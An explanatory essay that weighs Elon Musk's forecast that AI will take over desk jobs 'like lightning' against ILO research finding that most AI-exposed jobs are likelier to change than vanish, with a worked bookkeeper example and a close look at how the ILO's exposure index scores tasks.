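# Elon Musk's claim that AI will replace desk jobs "like lightning"

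## What Musk said, and how an old clip became news again

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, predicted on Joe Rogan's interview podcast in 2025 that artificial intelligence would take over computer-based jobs "like lightning", while physical work would last much longer. Almost a year later, in October 2026, news outlets reported the remark again and contrasted it with research from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers' bodies and trade unions set labour standards. ILO researchers expect AI to change most of the jobs it can affect rather than abolish them.

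That leaves two forecasts for desk jobs, meaning jobs that consist almost entirely of handling information on a computer. Which is more accurate depends on whether AI can do a whole job or only parts of it, whether customers will want more office work once it gets cheaper, and how fast employers act. The other half of Musk's remark raises the separate question of whether a plumber's job is really safer than an accountant's. These questions are easier to judge from Musk's exact words, because several versions with different meanings have circulated.

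### The interview

The remark comes from episode *#2404* of The Joe Rogan Experience, which is dated 31 October 2025 and runs for more than three hours. About two and a half hours in, a discussion of the US national debt led to the subject of jobs. Musk had spent some months that year cutting federal spending for the Trump administration. He told Rogan that spending cuts could only delay national bankruptcy, and that nothing but AI and robotics would make the economy grow fast enough to pay the debt. Rogan asked what would happen to the people whose work the machines take, and whether the answer would be a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everybody).

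Musk began by saying he expected "a high demand for jobs, but not necessarily the same jobs", according to Speak's *#2404*, an automatic transcript of the episode. He pointed to banks, which once filled buildings with people whose job title was "computer" and who added and subtracted on paper all day. Digital computers ended that job, and the people did something else. Musk said the same thing was now happening faster, and he called AI a "supersonic tsunami".

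Rogan then asked which new jobs AI would create, and Musk named only existing ones. He said that because AI is still digital, it can make people who work with their hands more productive, and he listed welding, electrical work, plumbing, cooking and farming. Jobs that involve "physically moving atoms" would exist for "a much longer time". He then made the famous claim that AI would take over anything digital, anything that is just someone doing something at a computer, "like lightning". Rogan offered "coding" as an example, and Musk repeated the claim, adding that such work would go the way manual calculation went, only much faster.

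Rogan also asked what kind of numbers they were talking about, but he went straight on to truck drivers and automated ports, and Musk discussed those instead. When Musk returned to office work, he said that desk jobs in which people process email or answer the phone "will be and are being eliminated" at a very rapid pace. He gave no figure or date. He then described a far future in which robots and AI make work optional and everybody has a "universal high income". He called this the benign scenario, but said there would be "a lot of trauma and disruption" even on the way to it.

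Speak's software produced the transcript without human editing. It labels the speakers only by number and garbles some words, such as the "at a" in "someone at a computer". But the most important sentences can be checked against *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs* (Alleyne, 2025), a report for the technology site eWeek that quoted the "high demand" and "like lightning" sentences less than two weeks after the episode. Apart from a tidied word or two, its quotations match the transcript.

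The full passage shows, as the clip does not, that Musk was fairly cheerful about employment as a whole. In his first answer, he predicted that people would lose particular kinds of job and find others. The "like lightning" sentence is about particular kinds of job, so it does not contradict that prediction, and his story about the human computers relies on both claims. "High demand for jobs" is harder to reconcile with a world in which nobody has to work. He most likely meant that a period of upheaval would come first and that work would "ultimately" become optional, but he did not say when the first would give way to the second.

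The missing date matters more, because a forecast of "like lightning" with no year attached is hard to prove wrong. The nearest thing to a timetable is the comparison with digital computers, and "much faster" than that could mean a wide range of speeds. The phrase "are being eliminated" is easier to test, because it describes something Musk thought was already under way in the autumn of 2025, and employment data ought to show it. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in January that AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve shaping physical matter, but that figure estimates what AI can do rather than how many people have lost jobs.

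The line between digital and physical work also isn't quite as clear as the quotation suggests. Driving a car moves atoms, yet Musk told Rogan in the same few minutes that cars would be autonomous.

### From "take over" to "purge"

The remark made news twice, first in November 2025. Alleyne used the verb "purge" in the headline and opened the article with a tsunami that could soon "wipe out" desk jobs. Musk said neither "purge" nor "wipe out". The article did include the "high demand for jobs" sentence, in the third paragraph. It mentioned only cooking and farming from Musk's examples of physical jobs, omitting welding, electrical work and plumbing.

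Another retelling sits in a database of AI incidents and hazards at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The entry, OECD's *Elon Musk Warns of Rapid AI-Driven Job Displacement*, has an AI-generated summary, according to which Musk warned that AI "will rapidly eliminate desk jobs". It keeps the comparison with manual calculation and omits the new jobs that Musk drew from it. The monitor classes the episode as a "hazard", its label for something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done any. (The OECD adds that such entries do not represent its official views.)

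A second round of coverage came eleven months later, when Benzinga, a financial news site, returned to the interview. On 22 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026) brought the story to a general audience. The outlet made the clip's age clear, with "resurfaced" in the headline and the year of the interview in the opening sentence. It also added research from the ILO, which the subheading summarised as a caution that exposure to AI is more likely to change many jobs than to eliminate them.

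This second version differs from the recording in small but important ways. IBTimes UK wrote that "skilled trades" might remain in demand for longer, a phrase Musk never uses when he talks to Rogan about jobs. He listed welding, electrical work and plumbing, which are skilled trades, but he also included cooking and farming, and meant physical work in general. According to the subheading, Musk also said that coding could be especially vulnerable. "Coding" was Rogan's word. Musk repeated his sentence straight after it, so he presumably agreed, but he did not single programmers out. The press has also made the claim milder, as well as harsher. Musk said "anything that is digital", while the outlet's summary says AI "could" replace "some" computer-based work.

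*Take over*, *replace* and *eliminate* mean different things when applied to jobs. If AI takes over a job, it does the work, but a person may stay on to supervise it or move to other duties at the same firm. If AI replaces work, the firm may also keep the person, since it may have replaced only part of what they did. If AI eliminates a job, the position is gone. Musk himself, not the journalists covering him, moved from the weakest of these verbs to the strongest in about two minutes, and he seems to have treated them as equivalent. Most of the dispute with the ILO comes from the differences in their meaning.

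Musk has not always made the claim so strongly. In late September 2026, Sri (2026), a user of the newsletter platform Substack, transcribed a clip in which Musk tells a reporter that jobs "have always changed" and that he expects "an evolution of roles". If the transcription is right, his language in the clip was much like the ILO's.

### A bookkeeper's week

Economists who study automation usually start with tasks rather than whole jobs. A *task* is one piece of work, such as entering an invoice. They treat an *occupation*, a kind of job such as bookkeeper, as a bundle of tasks.

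A hypothetical bookkeeper at a small firm spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week entering invoices, 8 writing monthly summaries for clients, and 16 on calls to clients to ask what an odd payment was for or explain why the tax bill has gone up. In this example, AI can now read invoices and enter them correctly, and can draft a passable summary, but cannot handle the calls.

The bookkeeper's job then has a high *exposure* to AI, because AI could technically do or assist with tasks that fill 24 of the 40 hours. (Researchers score exposure in various ways, and hours are the simplest unit.) The firm may not have bought any AI software yet, and may never do so because of cost, distrust or the owner's preference for keeping things as they are. Exposure describes what the technology could do with the job's tasks, so the score would be the same whether the firm later hired bookkeepers or sacked them.

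Now the firm buys the software. AI enters the invoices instead of the bookkeeper, which is *automation*. It also drafts the summaries, which the bookkeeper corrects in 4 hours instead of spending 8 hours writing them. This is *augmentation*, where AI helps a worker with a task that the worker still does. The calls still take 16 hours, so the bookkeeper's work now takes 20 hours instead of 40.

What happens next depends on whether the firm finds more clients, not on AI. If it finds enough to fill the week again, the bookkeeper serves twice as many clients and spends 32 hours out of 40 on the phone. That is a different job, and some bookkeepers would hate it, but it has the same title. The ILO calls this *transformation*, meaning that the job continues with a changed mix of tasks.

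Suppose instead that the firm has four such bookkeepers and no new clients. Work that used to take 160 hours a week now takes 80, so two people can do it. The firm might dismiss the other two, or wait for them to leave and not replace them. Either way, it employs fewer bookkeepers because machines do part of their work, which is called *displacement*. To keep all four busy, the firm would need twice as much business.

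In the example, two of the four jobs went even though AI did not take over any of them entirely and the calls stayed with people throughout. Part of the saving came from augmentation, which people often describe as the harmless use of AI. An employer who needs fewer hours of work faces the same choice whether AI saved those hours by doing a task or by helping with it.

A survey of the firm would show that both remaining bookkeepers' jobs had changed and that no occupation had disappeared, but a count of the payroll would show that half the staff had gone. "Most exposed jobs will change" and "there will be far fewer desk workers" can both be true of the same office. Displacement also differs from unemployment. If the two who left find work elsewhere, the economy has fewer bookkeepers but just as many workers, which is what Musk's "not necessarily the same jobs" amounts to.

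Musk's forecast for the occupation is more drastic than what happens in this example. His precedent is the human computer, an occupation that disappeared entirely. For bookkeepers to disappear too, AI would have to do all of their tasks, including the calls. Musk seems to think it will, since answering the phone was one of the two desk tasks he named to Rogan.

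## The case that computer work will be replaced first and fast

The clip that IBTimes UK revived contains Musk's conclusion but little of his reasoning. In two podcast interviews early in 2026, he explained at much greater length why AI could do all of a job like the bookkeeper's, including the phone calls. The Singju Post (2026) transcribed one of them, with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on the show Moonshots. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him for the other, and Patel published the transcript.

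### The argument

Musk never set out the steps in order. In about the strongest form they can take, they are:

1. A desk job consists of reading information and changing it.
2. Software can do both without a body, so an AI that uses a computer as well as a person does can do the whole job.
3. Once an AI model can do a task, its developer can supply copies to every employer at low cost.
4. Physical work needs robots, and factories have to build those one by one.
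5. Companies that give their work to AI will outcompete companies that don't, which must then follow or close.

Therefore AI will replace computer work before physical work, and will do it fast.

The idea that a desk job is only information applies to phone calls as well as typing, since a call is just sound travelling in two directions. Collison described what Musk has in mind as a "very talented remote worker", which suggests a rough test. A job doesn't require a physical body if an employee could do it from home for a boss they never meet.

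That removes only the physical obstacle. The AI also has to be good enough at every task in the job for an employer to let it work unsupervised, and Musk predicts this without arguing for it. xAI's MacroHard project aims at what he calls digital human emulation, meaning software that can do anything a person with a computer can do. He described it as a "self-driving computer" and said xAI would follow much the same path that Tesla took with self-driving cars. That comparison gives some reason to expect delay. When the talk turned to robots, Collison pointed out that self-driving demonstrations were impressive ten years ago and that the taxi services are only now growing. Office software may well spread sooner, because a mistake in an invoice doesn't endanger lives, but it also has to get from a good demonstration to a dependable product.

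If the emulator works, the case for speed is strong. Office software often spreads slowly because somebody has to connect it to a company's existing systems, many of them old, and Musk agrees that this is "extremely slow". An AI that uses a computer the way a person does needs no such connection. His example is customer service, which he puts at about 1% of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars. Many companies already pay outside firms to answer their customers. An AI could use the same programs as those firms' staff for a fraction of the price, and the company would have nothing to install. Each copy of the AI needs computing power but no training of its own, whereas employers have to train every new clerk.

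Even Musk expects robots to take longer than software. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and he told Patel that production always starts "agonizingly slow". It will be slower than usual for Optimus because no supplier makes the parts, so Tesla had to design the motors, gears and sensors itself. He thinks the third version could reach about a million robots a year. Training the robots also takes longer. Patel noted that Tesla's cars collect driving data from millions of owners, while nobody will buy robots that don't work yet. Musk agreed that this is an important limitation, and plans to have 10,000 to 30,000 robots practise tasks in a sort of academy. He expects the pace to pick up sharply once robots can build robots.

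Cheap copies won't replace workers unless employers use them, and Musk accepts that many employers will carry on as before. When Diamandis asked when all white-collar work would be gone, Musk gave no date and said there was "a lot of inertia". He thinks overcoming it takes competition, with companies that use more AI threatening those that use less. He expects the eventual winners to employ nobody. He compares a company with a few people left in it to a spreadsheet in which a person works out a few of the cells by hand, which would be slower and less reliable than one calculated entirely by computer. He thinks such a company will compare just as badly with one that is entirely AI. He told Patel that making human companies more productive is "simply a short-term thing".

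Musk's spreadsheet analogy assumes that AI is better than people at every task, which he needs to show. A computer is better than a person at arithmetic, so having a person calculate any cell makes the spreadsheet worse. But if an AI were right in most cells and badly wrong in a few, a person who took over those few would make the spreadsheet better. Competition pushes people out of the tasks that AI does better or more cheaply, but it also gives employers a reason to keep them for the rest, so companies without people will win only if AI is good at everything.

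The arguments about what desk work consists of and whether software can do it concern ability. The arguments about copying and competition concern speed. The time it takes to build robots is also mostly a matter of speed, although robots lack some skills that people have. "First" is much easier to defend than "fast", because AI could start replacing office work before plumbing and still take thirty years to finish if it stayed unreliable or employers were slow to adopt it.

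### Musk's dates

Musk gave Rogan no deadline. In other interviews and speeches he has given several, though not all for the same thing:

- In May 2024 he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that any job would be optional in the long term, something people did as a hobby. Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'*, reported that he set no date. He put the chance of a "benign" outcome, in which probably nobody has a job and nobody lacks anything, at 80%.
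- In November 2025 he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. The deadline is therefore between 2035 and 2045. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, quoted nearly the same forecast from another podcast: less than 20 years, and perhaps as few as 10 or 15.
- In January 2026 he told Diamandis that AI was "pretty close" to being able to replace half of all jobs. He immediately narrowed this to white-collar jobs, in the same answer as his "half or more" remark. This is a claim about the present, so it has no deadline.
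- The same month, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that robots would be doing surgeons' jobs within three years, which means by January 2029.
- He told Patel that he would be surprised if digital human emulation, meaning AI that can do anything a human with a computer can do, wasn't solved by the end of 2026.

The last of these forecasts reaches its deadline within weeks. It is the most useful for judging his argument because it concerns the ability that everything else depends on. But none of the forecasts is about how many desk jobs will be gone by a particular year, although "like lightning" is a claim about how fast those jobs will go.

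Musk's dates also limit how long manual jobs could last. Work can't become optional for everybody until robots do the plumbing, and under his November 2025 forecast that would happen by 2045 at the latest. So when he told Rogan that physical jobs would last "a much longer time", he can't have meant more than about two decades. On his timetable, robots will be doing surgery, which is also physical work, by 2029. He was more cautious about his own factories. When asked how much of the human work at a large Tesla plant the third Optimus could do, he said perhaps 10 to 20%, maybe more, and that he wasn't sure.

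Forecasts of a world with little work have been wrong before. Royle recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that technology would allow a 15-hour working week by 2030. Productivity rose enormously, but people didn't take the gain as leisure. Keynes misjudged what people and employers would do with better machines, and Musk could make the same mistake even if he is right about AI.

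### "An evolution of roles"

Musk spoke more mildly of an "evolution of roles" on 29 September 2026, when he talked to reporters at the White House beside President Trump. As he promised everyone better medical care, a reporter called out that people without a job wouldn't get it, according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). ("SI" is superintelligence, the name for AI that Trump had made official that day.) Musk predicted the change in roles instead of mass job losses, and cited Trump for the claim that unemployment hadn't risen and demand for workers was strong, according to *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

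Much of this fits what he had said before. He again used the example of human computers, and a steady unemployment rate doesn't contradict his claim to Rogan that desk jobs "are being eliminated". Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance'*, took him to mean that demand for labour could remain strong during the transition. His plans for Tesla are consistent with that reading. He told Patel that the company would employ more people as robots took on factory work, because its output would grow much faster than its workforce.

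He had not given up the long-term forecast either. In the same remarks he promised a universal high income, which would be largely unnecessary if everyone kept their wages. A month later he wrote on X that saving money for the distant future was "pointless". Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, cited the post alongside similar advice from January.

The speed Musk predicted is harder to reconcile with "evolution of roles". He told Patel that companies without people would far outperform the rest, and that this would happen "very quickly". Employees who hear that their role will evolve expect to keep it in some form, and the human computers didn't keep theirs. If Musk still believes what he said early in the year, he described the mild first phase at the White House and left out what he thinks comes after it.

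### Amodei and others

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has made a more precise forecast than any of Musk's. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% in one to five years. He was thinking particularly of technology, finance, law and consulting, and accused AI companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* also reported his view that most people had no idea this was about to happen.

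Amodei and Musk both expect AI to replace easier office work first. Musk told Patel that customer service was a good place to start because it doesn't take rare skill, and that AI would then progress to harder jobs such as chip design. But Musk told Rogan that demand for jobs would be high, while Amodei thinks mass unemployment could occur during an economic boom.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* supports the gloomier view by describing AI as a general substitute for labour. The human computers could move to other desk jobs because the machines that replaced them did only arithmetic. A bookkeeper who loses work to an AI that can also do payroll, scheduling and customer service has fewer other jobs to move to. This is a serious objection to Musk's point that jobs have always changed, and it follows from his own belief that AI will soon do anything a person can do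 at a computer.

In July, Fortune (2026) judged that Amodei's framing had shifted considerably over the past year, though it said the January essay renewed the warning. The same month, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. His finding rules out the earliest version of the forecast, that unemployment would reach 10% within a year, but the forecast has until 2030 to come true.

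Others go further. Royle quotes Avital Balwit, Anthropic's chief of staff, who expects most jobs, including Balwit's own, to become obsolete within a few years. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expects AI to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, and thinks both physical and intellectual work will lose their value. Khosla warns that without government action, the result could be an "economic dystopia" in which wealth collects at the top, and he wants a universal basic income to prevent it.

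All of these people work for AI companies or have invested in them, so their agreement counts for less than it would among outsiders. But people inside the companies see new models before the public does, which is a reason to take them seriously about what AI can do, though not about how fast an insurance company will reorganise its claims department.

### Universal high income

Musk's answer to the loss of jobs is a "universal high income". Unlike a basic income, it doesn't have to be a payment from the state. He told Diamandis his best guess was that AI and robots would increase output faster than the money supply grew, so prices would fall until people could have whatever they wanted. He admitted that he hadn't worked it all out, and he expected social unrest along the way. Low prices don't help people who have no income, so someone would still have to give them money, and he didn't explain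 who. Royle points out that larger homes in better locations would also stay scarce. Economists dispute the size of the boom too. Kanchwala cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI will lift the economy by only about 1% by 2035.

### What Musk stands to gain

Musk is trying to sell what he predicts. xAI develops AI models, and Tesla hopes to sell humanoid robots. He told Patel that a working digital human would open up "trillions of dollars of revenue". Patel had just put xAI's revenue at a reported $1 billion, against $20 billion for OpenAI. If AI will soon do all computer work, a company that is far behind today may still be very valuable. An investor who expects AI only to speed up office workers has less reason to buy its shares. Musk's wealth depends on what investors expect from his companies. *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*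 (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that SpaceX's public offering made him the world's first trillionaire in June 2026.

Dellinger doubts that Musk believes his own forecast, and asks why a man who expects abundance would go to court over a pay package worth $139 billion. It's a fair question, though someone who expects money to stop mattering in 10 or 20 years might still want it until then.

Musk's commercial interest is a good reason to discount his dates, especially where he relies on knowledge that nobody else can check. For example, he told Patel that xAI could see a path to the digital human but declined to describe the path. His interest is not a reason to reject the argument, because people with nothing to sell can check whether an AI handles a bookkeeper's calls properly, what it costs to run a thousand copies, and how many robots leave the factory each year. Commercial interest also doesn't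 always push a forecast in one direction. Amodei's warning may attract employers who want to cut staff, but The Decoder reported that he also suggested taxing every AI response, including those from Anthropic's own product.

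## The ILO's case that most exposed jobs will change rather than disappear

Musk reasons from what AI will be able to do, whereas researchers at the ILO started with long lists of the tasks people do at work. They assessed how far generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request, could automate each task. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Generative AI and Jobs* that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure, and that "transformation of jobs is the most likely impact".

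The ILO produced Working Paper 140 with NASK, a Polish government research institute. The paper gives its authors' views, not necessarily the ILO's, but later ILO reports rely on the same index.

### How the researchers scored the tasks

The ILO's earlier index, from 2023, was simpler. Its researchers had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, score every task in the job descriptions of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. The classification dates from 2008 and covers more than 400 occupations, with an average of between seven and eight tasks each. For the new index, the team wanted more detail and some human judgement. Poland's labour ministry keeps a much longer list, with 29,753 tasks for 2,541 occupations, and updates it regularly.

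That was too many tasks for a survey, so the team drew a representative sample of 2,861 and recruited 1,640 workers through a Polish online research platform. Each person saw 35 tasks from their own broad field, such as management or clerical work. For each task, they set a slider between 0 (generative AI can't automate the task at all) and 100 (it can fully automate the task). After removing "don't know" answers and people who gave too many of them, the team had 52,558 scores, or about 18 per task.

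Workers were surveyed because they know their own jobs better than outsiders do. But the fields were so broad that, for 91.5% of the tasks, respondents reported doing nothing similar in their own work. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. Most of the scores are therefore guesses by people who worked in roughly the right field but didn't do the task and had little experience with generative AI.

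Experts from the ILO, NASK and the ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks and changed the survey scores they disagreed with. They lowered scores for manual tasks, while for office tasks they raised some and lowered others. For example, survey respondents had given the task of estimating a household budget 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experts raised it to 0.64.

The team chose these experts for their knowledge of labour markets and did not require expertise in building AI. It argued that technologists tend to overrate what their technology can do in a workplace, and pointed to old forecasts about garment factories that underestimated how hard it is to stitch soft cloth. Musk is the kind of forecaster this choice was meant to guard against. But someone who has studied clerical work for twenty years may make the opposite error and underrate a model that came out last month.

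The team then used two AI models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, to reconcile the scores. Each model received both groups' scores for each task, along with a note that one group had practical knowledge of the work and the other had more theoretical knowledge. Each then proposed a final score and gave reasons. Their proposals were very similar, with a correlation of 0.96, and the team averaged them. In all six examples that the paper prints, the result is closer to the experts' score than to the workers'. The models also adjusted the scores for the 2,253 tasks that the experts hadn't seen, based on similar tasks that the experts had seen.

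Finally, the team used these 2,861 scores to score all 3,265 tasks in the international classification. For each task, they gave GPT-4o the 30 most similar tasks with their scores, plus the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks, and asked for a score in line with them. They reviewed 364 of the results by hand because those scores differed by more than a quarter from the 2023 scores. They also calculated occupation averages from the international tasks and from the Polish ones, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets.

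That is good evidence that the method is consistent, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because nobody tested them by giving the tasks to an AI model and checking its work. A score of 0.64 is a considered opinion from around the start of 2025 about how far AI could automate a task, not a probability or a share of working hours.

### From scores to gradients

An average score may not distinguish a job with five middling tasks from a job with three tasks that AI can do and two that it can't, even though the second job still needs somebody. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore sort occupations by both the mean of their task scores, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean.

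| Category | Rule | Example | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest exposure) | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Software developers | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Graphic and multimedia designers | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shop sales assistants | 0.38 | 0.16 |
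| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4, but in no gradient | Lawyers | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Not exposed | None of the above | Judges | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Only the four gradients count as exposed. For Gradient 4, a high average isn't enough. Subtracting σ from μ gives the score of a task that is well below average for the job, and even that has to reach 0.5. In Gradients 1 and 2 the test runs upwards: the average is low, but some tasks score well above it. (The second condition for Gradient 3 does nothing, since any job with a mean of 0.5 meets it.)

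Suppose a job has five tasks that score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean score (μ) is 0.52 and the standard deviation (σ) is about 0.23, which puts the job in Gradient 3. The two lowest-scoring tasks still depend mostly on a person. If AI improves and those two tasks rise to 0.6 while the others stay the same, μ rises to 0.66 and σ falls to 0.08. That makes μ − σ 0.58 and moves the job to Gradient 4, even though the work itself hasn't changed.

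Many real occupations are close to that line. Based on the published figures, 18 of the 38 occupations in Gradient 3 would move up to Gradient 4 if every task score rose by 0.05, among them secretaries, bank tellers, applications programmers and economists. Receptionists' mean score would rise from 0.57 to 0.62, which is too high for Gradient 3, but their task scores vary too much for Gradient 4. Read literally, the rules would then class them as "not exposed". No occupation fell into this gap in 2025, and the researchers would presumably close it if one did.

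The rules can also count one job as exposed but not another with a higher mean score. Car, taxi and van drivers have a mean of only 0.28, but their task scores vary so much that they are placed in Gradient 1 and count as exposed. Lawyers have a higher mean but don't count as exposed because their scores are more even.

### One worker in four

The researchers combined the gradients with the ILO's estimates of how many people work in each occupation. About 24% of the world's workers are in an exposed occupation, with 20.5% in Gradients 1 to 3 and 3.3% in Gradient 4. The exposed share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income countries, where fewer people work in offices.

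Gradient 4 jobs employ 4.7% of working women and 2.4% of working men, largely because women hold more of the clerical jobs. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6% and 3.5%.

Gradient 4 contains 13 occupations. Eight are clerical, and the other five are securities dealers, financial analysts, loan officers, call-centre salespeople and web developers. Data entry clerks have the highest mean of any occupation, at 0.70, followed by typists at 0.65. So even for data entry, the researchers did not think that generative AI could do everything.

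The 3.3% is a share of all jobs worldwide, including farming, building and cleaning, which Musk's "like lightning" claim wasn't about, so it isn't the share of office jobs in serious trouble. Gradient 4 makes up about 14% of *exposed* jobs, which is closer to his subject. The match is still imperfect, because the exposed group includes shop assistants and taxi drivers, who don't have desk jobs, and leaves out lawyers, who mostly do.

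Gradients 3 and 4 together approximate desk work better. In high-income countries, they account for 17.3% of all employment and half of the exposed jobs. The figure of 3.3% for highly exposed jobs would therefore give an office worker in one of these countries far too reassuring an impression.

### From exposure to "transformation"

The ILO concludes from these scores that most exposed jobs will be transformed rather than eliminated, because few occupations consist entirely of tasks that generative AI can do. A person still has to do the rest, so the job continues with a different mix of tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues describe an occupation's bundle of tasks as a buffer against full automation.

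How long desk jobs will include tasks that need people depends on how AI develops. The researchers call their estimates a "static snapshot" from the start of 2025 and say that they leave out both new jobs and technical advances that could automate more tasks. Musk predicts that later AI will do everything at a desk, so a list of tasks that still needed people in 2025 contradicts him only if there is reason to think those tasks will stay out of AI's reach, and the index doesn't provide one.

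The revision of the 2023 scores gives limited and mixed evidence about how such estimates change. In 2023, tasks such as taking meeting notes and making appointments scored as high as 0.9. Two years of experience showed that these tasks still took substantial human effort, so the researchers lowered their scores, and the average for clerical occupations fell. Over the same period, scores rose for web developers, database specialists, and financial and software jobs, because AI models had learned to handle images, audio and video and had begun to carry out tasks with several steps. Musk's argument does not account for the way experience can lower estimates of how well AI does some office tasks.

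The main problem with this argument is that somebody having to stay doesn't mean everybody will. In the earlier example, calls to clients remained human work throughout, but the firm still needed only two of its four bookkeepers. Gmyrek and colleagues accept that greater efficiency may mean fewer workers, and that even partial automation could reduce demand for the more exposed occupations if those jobs don't take on new tasks. They also warn that the remaining tasks may add up to a job that nobody wants or can keep doing, as with the bookkeeper who spends 32 hours a week on the phone.

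*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which relies on the ILO's scores, lists two main criticisms of exposure measures. One concerns how they get from tasks to occupations, and the other concerns the gap between theoretical exposure and what people actually use AI for. The first applies directly to Working Paper 140. The researchers gave every task the same weight because neither the Polish list nor the international one records how much time a task takes or how important it is.

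If a bookkeeper's tasks score 0.9 for entering invoices, 0.6 for writing summaries and 0.2 for calling clients, the plain average is 0.57. Weighted by hours, the average is 0.78 for a bookkeeper who spends 30 hours a week on invoices and 5 on each of the other tasks, and 0.34 for one who spends 30 hours on calls and 5 on each of the others. The ILO's method would give both bookkeepers the same score.

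The task lists have a related problem. The actual score for accounting and bookkeeping clerks is 0.64, with a σ of only 0.07. With so few tasks per occupation, a spread that narrow rules out any task as hard to automate as the calls. Either the researchers thought AI would be good at every part of the job, or the official description leaves out the awkward parts, such as chasing a client for a missing receipt. The second seems at least as likely, since job descriptions tend to list formal duties. If the description does leave those parts out, the index overstates how much of a clerk's week AI could take over.

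*Disruption without Dividend?*, a later ILO paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), associates Gradients 1 and 2 with augmentation, where AI helps a worker, and Gradients 3 and 4 with a higher risk of automation. It puts about 17% of the world's jobs in the first pair and 8% in the second. Since the first pair makes up about two-thirds of exposed jobs, "most exposed jobs will change" is a fairly good description worldwide. It is doubtful for rich countries, where the 2025 paper places half of exposed jobs in Gradients 3 and 4.

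The distinction between even and uneven exposure has some support from outside the ILO. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite research by Hampole and colleagues, which used data from a US online platform. Demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks to AI increased, but rose when that exposure was more uneven across tasks. This is what one would expect if having a few tasks that AI can't do protects a job.

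The ILO brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), by economists from the ILO and two universities, says exposure measures "should not be used to forecast job losses". It recommends using them as early warnings of where the content of work is likely to change. The measures leave out wages, the cost of the software, regulation, and whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. They also depend on judgements that may be wrong. Workers may misjudge AI out of fear or unfamiliarity, experts may be too optimistic about it, and ratings produced by AI models may overstate what AI can do.

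The warning also limits what the ILO can claim against Musk, because exposure can't show whether jobs will disappear or stay. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics. No machine ever learned to clean and adjust typewriters, so their tasks would have scored close to zero, but the mechanics lost their jobs because offices stopped using typewriters.

It also points out that highly exposed occupations require similar skills, so people who lose work in one compete for jobs in the others. This bears on Amodei's objection that displaced office workers will have nowhere to go. Bookkeeping clerks might look for payroll work, but payroll clerks are in Gradient 4 as well. An index that scores each occupation separately can't measure this competition.

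### The reply that jobs gain new tasks

Gmyrek and colleagues respond to the criticism that they looked only at existing tasks by pointing to software, web and database jobs. Earlier technology created these jobs, and workers have kept finding new things to do with it. The researchers argue that the current tasks in these occupations may be highly exposed, but that the occupations also have a strong capacity to develop new ones, as bank tellers did after cash machines arrived. They leave open whether employers will retrain their current staff or replace them with younger specialists, and think policy will largely decide this.

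This is a reasonable expectation about programmers in the next few years. It is harder to apply to data entry clerks, whose occupation has much less obvious room to grow. It also assumes that people will be better than AI at the new tasks, an assumption Musk and Amodei reject. The index can't be used to decide between these views because it covers only tasks that already exist.

The ILO has the stronger argument about the near term. Gmyrek and colleagues call their figures an upper limit on the employment that AI could affect if everyone adopted it fully, and they list many obstacles to full adoption, including poor internet connections, missing skills, high costs and reluctance. They suggest that few people would want to watch an avatar read the evening news, and that a bank may prefer to have a person approve mortgages even when software could. Musk argues that competition will overcome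 such reluctance. He may be right about the bank's back office, where customers never see who does the work.

### Poorer countries and Southeast Asia

The buffer doesn't protect everyone equally. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used survey data for 49 countries to estimate which exposed workers have internet access, without which generative AI is of little use. In poorer countries, people in the jobs most open to automation usually have a connection already, since they work in offices, but many of the people whom AI might help don't. Only 4.3% of shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau are online, compared with nearly all of those in Poland.

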